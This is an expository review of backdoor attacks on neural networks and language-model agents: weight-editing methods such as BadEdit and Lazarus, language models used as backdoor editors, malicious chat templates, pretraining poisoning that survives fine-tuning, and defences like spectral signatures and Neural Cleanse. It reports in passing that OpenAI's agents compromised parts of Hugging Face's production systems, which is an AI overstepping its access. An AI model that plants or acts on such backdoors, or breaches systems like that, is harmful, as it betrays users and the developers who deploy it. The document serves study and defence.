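An attacker can put a backdoor into a finished model by changing some of the weights in its file. The attacker calculates the new values, by hand or with a program, and saves the result as an ordinary checkpoint. Data poisoning and tampered losses instead rely on training to produce the weights that contain the backdoor.

Editing a finished model's weights requires much less of an attacker than the earlier attacks did. He doesn't need the training data or a poisoning budget, which is the number of poisoned examples he can get into the training set unnoticed. He also needs little computing power, because the honest developer has already trained the model. But he does need write access to the weights, which a data supplier never has.

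The spare capacity that Manoj and Blum describe helps explain why editing can work. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and again suppose that one corner pixel is black (0) in every clean photo:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{i \neq c} w_i x_i + w_c x_c, \qquad x_c = 0 \text{ for clean photos}$$

The weight $w_c$ has no effect on clean photos. If they score between −5 and 5, and a positive score means "speed limit", an attacker who sets $w_c$ to 20 gives every photo with a white corner pixel ($x_c = 1$) a score of at least 15. Real networks rarely have a weight with no effect on clean photos, so an attacker has to find parts that have little effect and change them without making the network much worse on those photos.

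### From retrained neurons to handmade edits

Early work on backdooring image classifiers still involved some training. In 2018, Liu and others built a trigger from inside a network and retrained selected neurons to recognise it, according to *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026).

*Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (Dumford and Scheirer, 2018) altered a face-recognition model's weights directly, without retraining, so that it would accept one particular stranger as one particular enrolled user. A program made random changes to a layer's weights and kept the version that accepted the stranger most often. It rejected any version that lost 1.5 percentage points or more of accuracy on everyone else. The stranger's own face is the trigger, so he doesn't have to wear anything or alter a photo.

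Dumford and Scheirer write that the attack needs no access to training or test data. The search does need photos to test each version on, but an attacker can collect those himself. Dumford and Scheirer compare the result to a rootkit, a program that gives an intruder lasting, hidden access to a computer he has already broken into. The comparison fits because their attacker must first break into the system that holds the network, which he can do after the network has gone into use.

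Garg and Goel (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, showed how close a backdoored checkpoint can be to the original. They allowed no weight to move by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_i \lvert \theta'_i - \theta_i \rvert \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the changed ones. Within this limit, the method used gradient steps on a loss that covered both the original model's predictions and the trigger, so it is closer to restricted training than to editing by hand. It worked on several image and text tasks.

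Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, implanted backdoors by setting a finished network's weights directly, without any training. This was possible because much of a finished network is dispensable. In an image network, about 90% of the filters (small sets of weights that respond to visual patterns) could each be switched off on its own with a loss of accuracy below 5%. An attacker can repurpose some of these dispensable parts, and about 100 ordinary images were enough to find suitable neurons.

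On four image datasets, the handmade backdoors had an attack success rate of at least 96% and reduced clean accuracy by at most about 3%. The poisoning attacks that Hong and colleagues used for comparison altered between 5% and 20% of the training data. A model that lost 3% could still fail a strict acceptance test, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tampered loss code did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet. Hong and colleagues also describe poisoning as the only way anyone had implanted a backdoor until then, which overlooks Dumford and Scheirer's work.

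### From facts to behaviours in language models

Researchers developed model editing to correct mistakes in language models. It changes a few weights so that a model gives a different answer to one factual question, such as who runs a company, without changing its other knowledge. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted this technique to implant backdoors.

Correcting a fact in a model takes a single example, but implanting a backdoor takes more because the trigger has to work in any sentence, and the model represents the same word differently in different contexts. Li and colleagues used 15 examples, took about 120 seconds, and report success rates close to 100%. In their scenario, an attacker downloads a clean model, edits it, and uploads it again, presenting it as a good general-purpose model.

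To show what editing a model saves compared with training it, researchers first implanted a backdoor by fine-tuning GPT2-XL, an older language model, on poisoned film reviews. They measured how much this worsened the model's answers to questions unrelated to the reviews.

| Reviews available for fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Drop on unrelated questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,349 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 2.2 hours |
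| 1,500 | 97.4% | 26.3% | 0.5 hours |
| 150 | 89.5% | 27.1% | 0.2 hours |
| 15 | 73.7% | 24.9% | 200 seconds |

With 15 examples, editing is only 80 seconds faster than fine-tuning. Its larger advantages are a higher success rate and, according to Li and colleagues, little damage to the model's other abilities. But fine-tuning damaged the model about as much with 15 reviews as with 67,349, which suggests that the fine-tuning procedure was crude. A careful trainer would probably have mixed in some general text to preserve those abilities, so the comparison overstates editing's advantage.

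*Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) describes a very narrow edit, a small change to the weights that sets the model's response to one prompt chosen by the attacker. The attacker doesn't need the training data for this either, but has to send that exact prompt or get someone else to send it.

Editing a model to adopt a broad behaviour is harder than editing it to give a fixed answer. Earlier edits meant to disable a chat model's refusals made it begin its response with a word such as "Sure", but it often then refused anyway. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, changed the model's internal state instead of its opening words. They started from activation steering, in which a developer pushes a running model's internal representations in a direction associated with some behaviour, here compliance.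 Steering normally requires changes to the software that runs the model, and it affects every input. They built the push into the weights so that it occurs only when the trigger is present.

Yin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on four collections of harmful requests. With the trigger, the edited model complied with 60% to 85% of the requests. Without it, the compliance rate was at most four percentage points above the original model's on three collections and below it on the fourth. A version they backdoored by fine-tuning complied with 29% to 71% of triggered requests and did worse than the edited model on every collection, although a different fine-tuning recipe might have done better. They say the method needs a small set of examples, but they used 10,000 harmless prompts and 256 harmful ones, all from public sources.

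### Lazarus

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published an attack called Lazarus, which makes an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. The attacker can change the weights before the victim deploys the model, but cannot control the agent's software, its instructions or the machine it runs on. The method repurposes dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's normal output.

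Each repurposed neuron contributes one token of the command, so the attacker can produce only short commands. But a short command can download and run a longer program, and the damage that program can do depends on the permissions the victim has given the agent.

| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used to fit them | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
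| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The 27-billion-parameter model is clearly vulnerable, but an attacker needs more data to exploit it reliably than with the smaller model. With 23 examples, the attack worked about half as often as on the smaller model, and with a hundred times as much data the gap was still 16 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues call the 27-billion-parameter model and a third one, with 31 billion, "equally vulnerable", but the table doesn't support this for the 27-billion-parameter model.

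The figure of 23 examples also excludes the data the researchers used to choose the neurons and the separate validation set they used to pick the best of 18 settings. Only 7 of the 23 contained the trigger, but comparing those 7 with the thousand or so poisoned conversations in the SilentCall experiments understates how much data the researchers used.

The success rates also aren't directly comparable with SilentCall's. Zeng and colleagues took recorded agent sessions and checked whether the model would predict the whole command, which only printed a harmless marker, at the right point. An agent acting freely may reach that point in a different state, or never reach it. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which an agent built on the 8-billion-parameter model worked normally on a server for three turns. It then met a "connection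 refused" error, which was the trigger, and issued a command to download and run an outside script. This shows that the attack can work in a running agent, but not how often it succeeds.

The backdoor never activated in the recorded sessions without the trigger, which numbered 2,169 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The true rate of false activations could still be about 0.14%, or one in roughly 700 sessions, so they might reveal the backdoor in a heavily used agent.

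The edits had little or no effect on ordinary work. The original 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

Lazarus can implant a backdoor without training, but its best results depended on a very small amount of training. The attacker can calculate all the new weights directly, and in most of the tests this was enough for a high success rate, though it sometimes disturbed the model's normal output considerably. The results in the table come from a second version, which then adjusts the few edited neurons with several hundred gradient steps while everything else stays frozen. On the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced one measure of the disturbance, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, from 2.8 to 0.002.

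The command also has to match the format that the victim's agent software expects, or the software will treat it as ordinary text. An insider knows the format, but someone who publishes a model for strangers may not. Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit of the 27-billion-parameter model to many formats at once. The edit succeeded 75% and 26% of the time with two of those formats, and 40% of the time with a format it had not been fitted to.

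### Language models as editors

Zeng and colleagues write that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, autonomously discovered the idea behind Lazarus in February 2026. But according to TechRadar, one of the researchers had asked the agent to investigate whether a model could be given a backdoor without retraining.

Two other papers from November 2026 tested whether language models can carry out such edits from a plain description of the backdoor. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek Flash, a fairly cheap model, as the editor. The researchers gave it a model to edit, several hundred labelled reviews, and tools for inspecting weights and testing changes, but no access to gradients. They did not tell it which part of the model to change or how.

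The researchers tested a simple backdoor, which was meant to make the model classify positive reviews as negative when a particular symbol appeared in a particular place. They ran 18 sessions on three models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. The attack success rate averaged 99.2%, and 97.6% on reviews from a website that the editing model had not worked with. A session took 16.5 minutes on average and cost $1.74 in fees for the editing model, plus the use of one consumer graphics card.

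Much of the success came from repeated testing. In the editor's first attempts, strings that merely resembled the trigger also raised the error rate, by 25 to 55 percentage points. By the end of a session, the editor had reduced this increase to less than 4 points on average. The average was 6.5 points on the other website's reviews.

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) used five language models as editors and gave them much less help. The editors could read the weights and consult some reference material, but they had no examples and could not run the network they were editing. All five succeeded on a small network that reads handwritten digits, where one successful edit changed only six weights. Only GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, also succeeded on an image classifier and on a half-billion-parameter language model that sorts news articles. Its attack success rate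 was 100% on all three networks.

For the news classifier, Wang, Lu and Li also implanted the same backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data. Both methods succeeded every time. Clean accuracy was 94.8% in the original model, 94.5% after editing and 94.0% after poisoning. Fine-tuning a model this small also takes little compute, so editing mainly saved the attacker from collecting and poisoning data.

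These results suggest that an attacker may no longer need to understand the mathematics of editing, but they don't yet show that he can get a complex backdoor for $1.74. Both papers used classification tasks, where the backdoor only has to change one label into another, and the largest model had about 3 billion parameters. Lazarus produced whole commands in larger models, but human researchers spent months developing the method after the initial discovery.

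### Who can change a checkpoint?

The main remaining obstacle is getting write access to the model. A customer who can only send prompts to a company's model can't edit its weights. An attacker can either publish an altered copy of an open model or edit the model file inside the organisation that uses it.

An attacker can publish an altered copy of an open model without breaking into anything, since anyone may download the model, edit it and upload the result. The attacker still has to persuade people to use the copy, but many users already rely on copies made by strangers. Developers usually release models at full precision, and volunteers make the compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026) counted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for compressed models, on Hugging Face, the largest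 public site for sharing models. They write that users treat a high download count as an informal sign of safety. None of these studies measured how many people would download an unknown publisher's altered copy.

In 2023, the security company Mithril Security tested this route publicly by releasing PoisonGPT. According to Zeng and colleagues, the company edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to state one chosen falsehood, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. The altered model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. PoisonGPT was not a backdoor in the strict sense, because an ordinary question about the subject brought out the falsehood, but it showed that someone could publish an edited model without the usual tests revealing the change.

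The other route is through write access to the model. An employee who has it could alter the model shortly before deployment, after the training team has finished with it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that an outsider could get the same access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Developing a model in-house rather than downloading one is therefore no protection by itself. Break-ins at model-sharing sites are also a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. Zeng and colleagues mention that incident but do not report that the agents changed any weights.

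Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus, and neither the study nor the press coverage describes a real attack using a similar technique. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attack has occurred, because such a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, and a victim may never compare the weights with the original. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justifies preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence" (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*).

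### Clean weights in an altered package

An attacker who can publish a model file may not have to edit the weights. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation in the format the model expects. It runs every time the user sends a message. Fogel and colleagues studied templates that an attacker has altered to insert a hidden instruction into the model's input when a trigger phrase appears. The model then follows the instruction as it would any other.

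The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families. When the trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and in another test the models included the attacker's chosen web address more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of performance when the trigger was absent. The altered templates also made agents misuse their tools, and none of the defences against injected instructions in two agent benchmarks stopped this. Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag the files.

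The attacker in Fogel and colleagues' paper only has to distribute a modified file. They argue that this takes less access than earlier attacks, but the attacker in *BadEdit* also only has to distribute a modified file. A template attack doesn't require editing weights, and it works better on models that follow instructions well.

A template can also serve as the separate trigger detector that Gu and colleagues' dishonest trainer could not add. The weights remain identical to the original developer's, so comparing them reveals nothing. But the template, unlike the weights, is readable code, and the 1.8 million files on Hugging Face contain only 3,130 different templates. Someone who thinks to read the template can find the malicious addition, though it takes up fewer than ten lines in a program that may have hundreds.

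## Does the backdoor survive the victim's own later training?

Most victims train a model further after the attacker's part is over. A company that pretrains on poisoned web text will then fine-tune the model on its own data, and someone who downloads a checkpoint usually adapts it to their own task. This later training on clean data can nearly erase a backdoor or leave it almost intact.

### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

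Clean data rarely contradict a backdoor, because they lack the trigger. But the weights still move as the model learns the new task, and the backdoor depends on many of the same weights. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, approximate what one step of the victim's training does to the backdoor:

$$L_{\text{dirty}}(\Theta - \eta\, g_{\text{victim}}) - L_{\text{dirty}}(\Theta) \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{dirty}} \cdot g_{\text{victim}}$$

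Here $g_{\text{dirty}}$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss $L_{\text{dirty}}$, $g_{\text{victim}}$ is the gradient of the victim's own loss, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, the victim's training step raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor, although small errors can add up over thousands of steps.

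A rare trigger word gives the backdoor some protection from later training. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. Training on text that never contains the trigger word hardly changes that word's embedding, though it does change the layers that process the embedding.

Other triggers do occur in clean data. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data so that the length of the input became the trigger. Clean data normally include some inputs of the trigger length with correct answers, which act as cover samples. With 20 such examples in a text classifier's training data, a backdoor tied to one exact length succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% with 100 examples. The success rate of a backdoor that responded to any input above a certain length fell only from 98.0% to 94.9%. The model saw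 these examples together with the poison, so the test does not show how they would affect the backdoor in later training.

Wen and colleagues tested later training in a separate experiment, using a backdoor that made a model reveal its hidden instructions when the input passed a 64-token threshold. After they fine-tuned the backdoored model to sort news articles by topic, the attack success rate fell to about 40%, from nearly 100% on inputs a few tokens over the threshold. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one that never had the backdoor. Some of the articles were probably longer than 64 tokens, so the clean data may have contradicted the backdoor by pairing long inputs with topic labels, as well as shifting the weights.

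In the best-known earlier result, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors in their sleeper agents survived clean safety training. They had implanted those backdoors through fine-tuning, whereas poison posted on the web enters during pretraining, before any of the developer's fine-tuning.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor can survive that whole process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues commands in a terminal. The three stages were fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards commands that complete a task.

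The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The researchers ran each combination of size and trigger three times and tested the finished agents on about 1,000 requests, with 32 attempts at each.

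| Model size | File path: at least 1 success in 32 | File path: single attempt | Rare string: at least 1 success in 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the agent meets the trigger in different requests, but repeating the same request helps the attacker less. If every request with the rare string had a 1.8% chance of success, 32 attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time, not 10.5%. The successes must therefore be concentrated in a small share of the requests.

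Success rates also varied between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the three rates over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, while for the largest model they ranged only from 87.9% to 96.7%.

Differences in the test requests may explain much of the gap between the two triggers. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software. In the published example, the user asks the agent to use a remote setup script, and downloading and running a script is a natural response. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed any request to download or install something.

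The same difference makes it harder to tell how specific the file-path backdoor is. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and agents trained without poison never issued it. But these tests used general terminal tasks and the tasks written for the rare string. They included no setup requests with other file paths, so the 4-billion-parameter agent might also issue the command in response to some of those.

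Later training made the backdoor more effective in the largest model with the file-path trigger. Its success rate over 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversation format in which the agent works. The clean fine-tuning examples taught it to issue commands, and it then issued the attacker's as well. The other two stages hardly changed the rate, which was 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

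Those two stages were short, however. The second used 9,369 pairs of answers and the third used 200 tasks. Judging by the published running times, all three stages together took about 6% as much computing as pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model. A commercial developer might train for much longer on far more varied tasks, and the weights could then drift further.

The form of the poison also affects whether the backdoor survives. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. When the poison was sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts was 3.2% with file paths and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that clean conversations overwrite a learned way of responding more easily than a learned fact.

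### Far fewer poisoned documents

In these experiments, a poisoning rate of 0.1% means about 100 million tokens in roughly half a million documents. The researchers also tried smaller amounts, with one run for each setting. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, the results after all three stages were:

| Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | At least 1 success in 32 | Single attempt |
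|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The first row is the most successful of the three runs behind the earlier average of 10.5%. With only one run each, the two lower rates are too close to rank. A single-attempt rate of 0.07% is about one success in 1,400 attempts, so the backdoor is detectable but of little use to most attackers.

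The attack never succeeded at any model size tested with 250 documents, the number that was enough to make Souly and colleagues' pretrained models write gibberish. The documents in this attack were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. Even with 2,500, the file-path trigger had a success rate of zero in the two smaller models after the last training stage. Evidently, it takes far more poisoned data to make a model produce a specific command after a developer's later training than to make a pretrained model write gibberish.

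### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Hu and colleagues report that attack success rises with model size in every configuration, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Their main results with factual documents support the first claim, but one smaller experiment does not. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 20.8% over 32 attempts, compared with 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had less clean text, 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, so its poisoning rate was 2.5 times as high. With one run of each, the reversal could be partly chance, but it is a reason not to extrapolate the trend to models hundreds of times larger.

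Graf and colleagues found something closer to the opposite when they fine-tuned their company-preference models on clean instructions and conversations. They measured how much more often a poisoned model preferred the favoured company than an unpoisoned model of the same size did. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the differences in percentage points were:

| Model size | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning | Share kept |
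|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The overall decline also appears at lower poisoning rates, though the largest model kept around a fifth of the effect at those rates. The results for the two largest models are small enough for noise to matter, since the test used only 20 pairs of answers for each pair of companies.

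The most important difference between the two studies is probably the trigger. A preference for one company has no trigger, so it affects ordinary answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes how the model answers questions in general, so it can weaken the preference even if the clean data don't mention either company. A rare string or an unusual file path is less like anything in the clean data.

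The studies also measure different things. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to two prepared answers, which works just as well before the model has learned to hold a conversation. Hu and colleagues required the model to write a whole command in its final format. By that test, the largest agent's success rate roughly tripled after the later training, mostly because the pretrained model used the format so poorly.

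The amount of training data differs too, but this can't easily explain why the larger models kept less of the preference. Graf and colleagues increased pretraining in proportion to model size, so at the same poisoning rate the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poisoned data as the smallest. All the models then had the same fine-tuning. If anything, the extra poisoned data should have established the preference more firmly in the larger models. In the agent study, every model in the main comparison was trained on the same amount of poisoned data.

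Repetition might explain part of the decline. At a rate of 0.1%, the largest model must have seen each of the 40 question-and-answer pairs about the companies tens of thousands of times, so it may have memorised the wording without forming a broader preference that would carry over to new formats. The agent study used a huge variety of documents. Its sample conversations, which resemble the company claims more closely, also survived poorly, but their success still rose slightly with model size, so the form of the poison can't explain the whole difference.

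The two trends cover ranges of model size that hardly overlap. The steepest decline in the company experiments is below 709 million parameters, while the agent study starts at 600 million. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, the preference left after fine-tuning rose slightly at all three poisoning rates. Testing the same behaviour with and without a trigger across the full range of sizes would settle the question most directly, but nobody has done this yet.

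### Training the backdoor to withstand fine-tuning

An attacker who publishes a model can prepare for the victim's fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{dirty}}(\Theta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; -g_{\text{dirty}} \cdot g_{\text{victim}}\big)$$

The penalty is zero unless the two gradients conflict, and then it grows with the size of the conflict. It pushes training towards weights from which the victim's first step would not damage the backdoor.

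Take a model with only two weights, and suppose the victim's gradient is $(2, -3)$. Training moves against the gradient, so with a step size of 0.01 the victim's first step changes the weights by $(-0.02, 0.03)$. The attacker is choosing between two settings of the weights, A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor loss now | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Backdoor gradient | $(1, 2)$ | $(3, 1)$ |
| Product with the victim's gradient | $2 - 6 = -4$ | $6 - 3 = 3$ |
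| Change in backdoor loss after one step | $+0.04$ | $-0.03$ |
| Attacker's total loss with $\lambda = 0.1$ | $0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45$ | $0.10 + 0 = 0.10$ |

Without the penalty, the attacker would choose A, which starts with the lower backdoor loss. After one training step by the victim, A's loss is 0.09 and B's is 0.07, so the penalty leads him to choose B.

The calculation covers only the first of the victim's many training steps. The penalty also falls to zero once the backdoor is perfectly trained, whatever the victim's gradient is, because the backdoor's own gradient is then zero. The penalty is therefore mainly useful for steering the attacker's training before that point.

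The attacker doesn't have the victim's training program, so he has to estimate $g_{\text{victim}}$. Kurita and colleagues assume that he doesn't know her step size or other settings, but has either her dataset, which is plausible if it is public, or data from a similar task. He must therefore guess her task and labels, and he needs a trigger word that is rare in her data.

They tested this on BERT, a language model that many developers fine-tuned as a classifier at the time. The victim trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the trigger was meant to make the model label any review containing it as positive. The attacker used either the victim's data or reviews from IMDb, Yelp or Amazon. In a third version of the attack, the attacker also replaced the trigger word's embedding with the average embedding of ten words associated with positive reviews. Each table cell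 shows the attack success rate first under the victim's usual settings, then with smaller batches and a step size 2.5 times as large.

| Attacker's data | Ordinary poisoning | With the penalty | With the penalty and new embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own | 100% → 39.5% | 100% → 50.5% | 100% → 63.1% |
| IMDb | 14.5% → 10.3% | 99.8% → 29.6% | 100% → 52.8% |
| Yelp | 100% → 25.5% | 100% → 14.3% | 100% → 50.0% |
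| Amazon | 100% → 14.7% | 100% → 10.3% | 100% → 55.8% |

The penalty helped most in the IMDb row. In the other rows, ordinary poisoning already succeeded every time under the usual settings, so the penalty could only improve accuracy on clean reviews, which it did by about one or two percentage points. With the larger step size, the penalty alone did worse than ordinary poisoning for Yelp and Amazon, and most of the resilience for those two datasets came from combining the penalty with the new embedding.

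The attack was much weaker on a spam filter. Even when the attacker had the victim's own data, the penalty alone got only 0.4% of spam past the filter, the same as with no attack. Adding the new embedding raised this to 57.8%. Ordinary poisoning got 97.1% through but ruined the filter's performance on clean email. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam, such as get-rich-quick schemes, are too obvious for a trigger word to outweigh easily.

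They suggest that a victim can counter such attacks by fine-tuning with a step size almost large enough to make training fail. On the film reviews, this roughly halved the success of the strongest attack, but it also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by two percentage points. Large steps help to erase a backdoor that came with a downloaded model, but in Souly and colleagues' experiments they made it easier for poisoned fine-tuning data to implant a new one.

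### A backdoor that needs the victim's adaptation

Some victims adapt a model without changing its weights. In visual prompt learning, the victim trains a border of coloured pixels that, when placed around every image, makes the existing model perform a new task. She also needs a label mapping, which matches some of the model's original classes to her own. For example, she might read the model's first original class as "airplane". Because this training leaves the weights unchanged, it cannot remove a backdoor from them.

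Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, designed a backdoor for this situation, which is meant to work only when an image has both the victim's border and the attacker's trigger. The attacker doesn't know what border she will train, so he trains one of his own on similar data. He then freezes it and trains the model with the loss

$$L = \gamma\, L_{\text{dirty}} + \beta\, L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{original}}$$

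The first two terms use images from the victim's expected task with the border added, some with the trigger and some without. The third preserves the model's accuracy on its original task. The attacker then trains a new border for the changed model and repeats the process. Two rounds were enough in most experiments.

With a white square as the trigger and a standard image network called ResNet50, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of triggered CIFAR-10 images after the simulated victim had trained her own border. It also worked with other kinds of learned patch. On another ResNet, it succeeded 97.3% of the time when the victim used a fixed patch instead of a border.

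The evidence that the trigger does nothing without the border is less convincing. Yang and colleagues report that, on the original task, the backdoored model assigned 0.10% of triggered photos to the target class, the same as a clean model. They also report that both versions of ResNet50 misclassified exactly 24.16% of triggered photos. But by their figures, the backdoored version misclassified about 28% of photos without the trigger. Adding a white square to photos should not make a model more accurate, so one of these figures may be wrong.

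Like the attacker who prepares for fine-tuning, this attacker has to guess the victim's task. When he trained on a different collection of everyday photos with matching classes, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time and the victim's accuracy was normal. When he trained on faces labelled by gender, the attack succeeded 79.3% of the time, but the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.5%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. She would probably discard such a model. The attacker also needs her to use the label mapping he recommends, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well if she chooses another.

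If the attacker guesses the victim's task well, the backdoored model can be more attractive than a clean one. In the main ResNet50 experiment, the victim got 91.0% accuracy on clean images when she started from the backdoored model and 51.6% when she started from an unpoisoned one, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on her kind of task.

Changing the model's weights may not help the victim much. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored ResNet50 on 50,000 clean photos from its original task, then used the fine-tuned model to guide a second round of clean training. When they trained a new border afterward, the attack success rate was 99.1%, slightly higher than before. Accuracy on the victim's task fell from 91.0% to 81.7%, so the clean training had erased some of the useful skill the attacker added but left the backdoor in place.

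## What can the victim check on each route?

A victim who outsourced data can look for a backdoor in the data, during training, and in the finished model. A victim who outsourced the training can usually check only the weights, perhaps using a little clean data.

### Filtering the training data

A network trained on poisoned data usually represents the poisoned examples differently from clean examples with the same label. A stop sign with a yellow square and a genuine speed-limit sign may both be labeled "speed limit", but the network relies on the square for one and the printed number for the other. In a late layer, the representations of examples with that label therefore tend to form two groups.

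*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* describes two well-known filters that use this difference. For both, the victim first trains a model on all the data, poison included, and records how it represents each training example. Activation clustering then sorts the representations within each class into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. The other filter, spectral signatures, finds the direction $v$ in which the representations of a class vary most and gives each example a score:

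$$s_i = \big((A(x_i) - \bar{A}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

$A(x_i)$ is the representation of example $x_i$, and $\bar{A}$ is the average for its class. The earlier dataset has 990 genuine speed-limit signs and 100 stop signs mislabelled as speed-limit signs. Suppose the genuine signs lie near 0 along $v$ and the mislabelled signs near 5. The average is then about 0.46, so the genuine signs score about 0.2 and the mislabelled signs about 20.6. The victim deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

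The victim has to guess how many training examples to delete. If 100 are poisoned and she deletes 150, she loses 50 genuine signs. If she deletes only 50, half the poison remains, which may be enough for the backdoor. The filters also compare examples within a class, so they can't be applied directly to the text used to pretrain a language model, which has no classes.

### Training that limits the poison

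The victim can also train in a way that limits the influence of poison she hasn't found. For example, she can split the data into 500 separate groups, train one model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned example affects only the model trained on its group, so 100 poisoned examples can change at most 100 votes. Each changed vote narrows the leading label's lead by at most two, so the attacker can't overturn a lead of more than 200 votes, whatever the trigger.

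But each model learns from only a five-hundredth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate, and nobody is likely to pretrain 500 large language models. The guarantee is also worthless if the trainer is dishonest, because he can ignore the procedure.

### Testing a finished classifier

A victim who has only the weights and a few clean images can try to reconstruct the trigger. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images to a given label. In the notation used earlier for triggers, it solves

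$$\min_{m_p,\,p}\ \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x)), y_t\big) + \lambda \lVert m_p \rVert_1$$

for each possible label $y_t$. The last term adds up the entries of the mask, so it favours small patterns. Most labels need a large pattern, but a backdoor's target label needs only something like the trigger.

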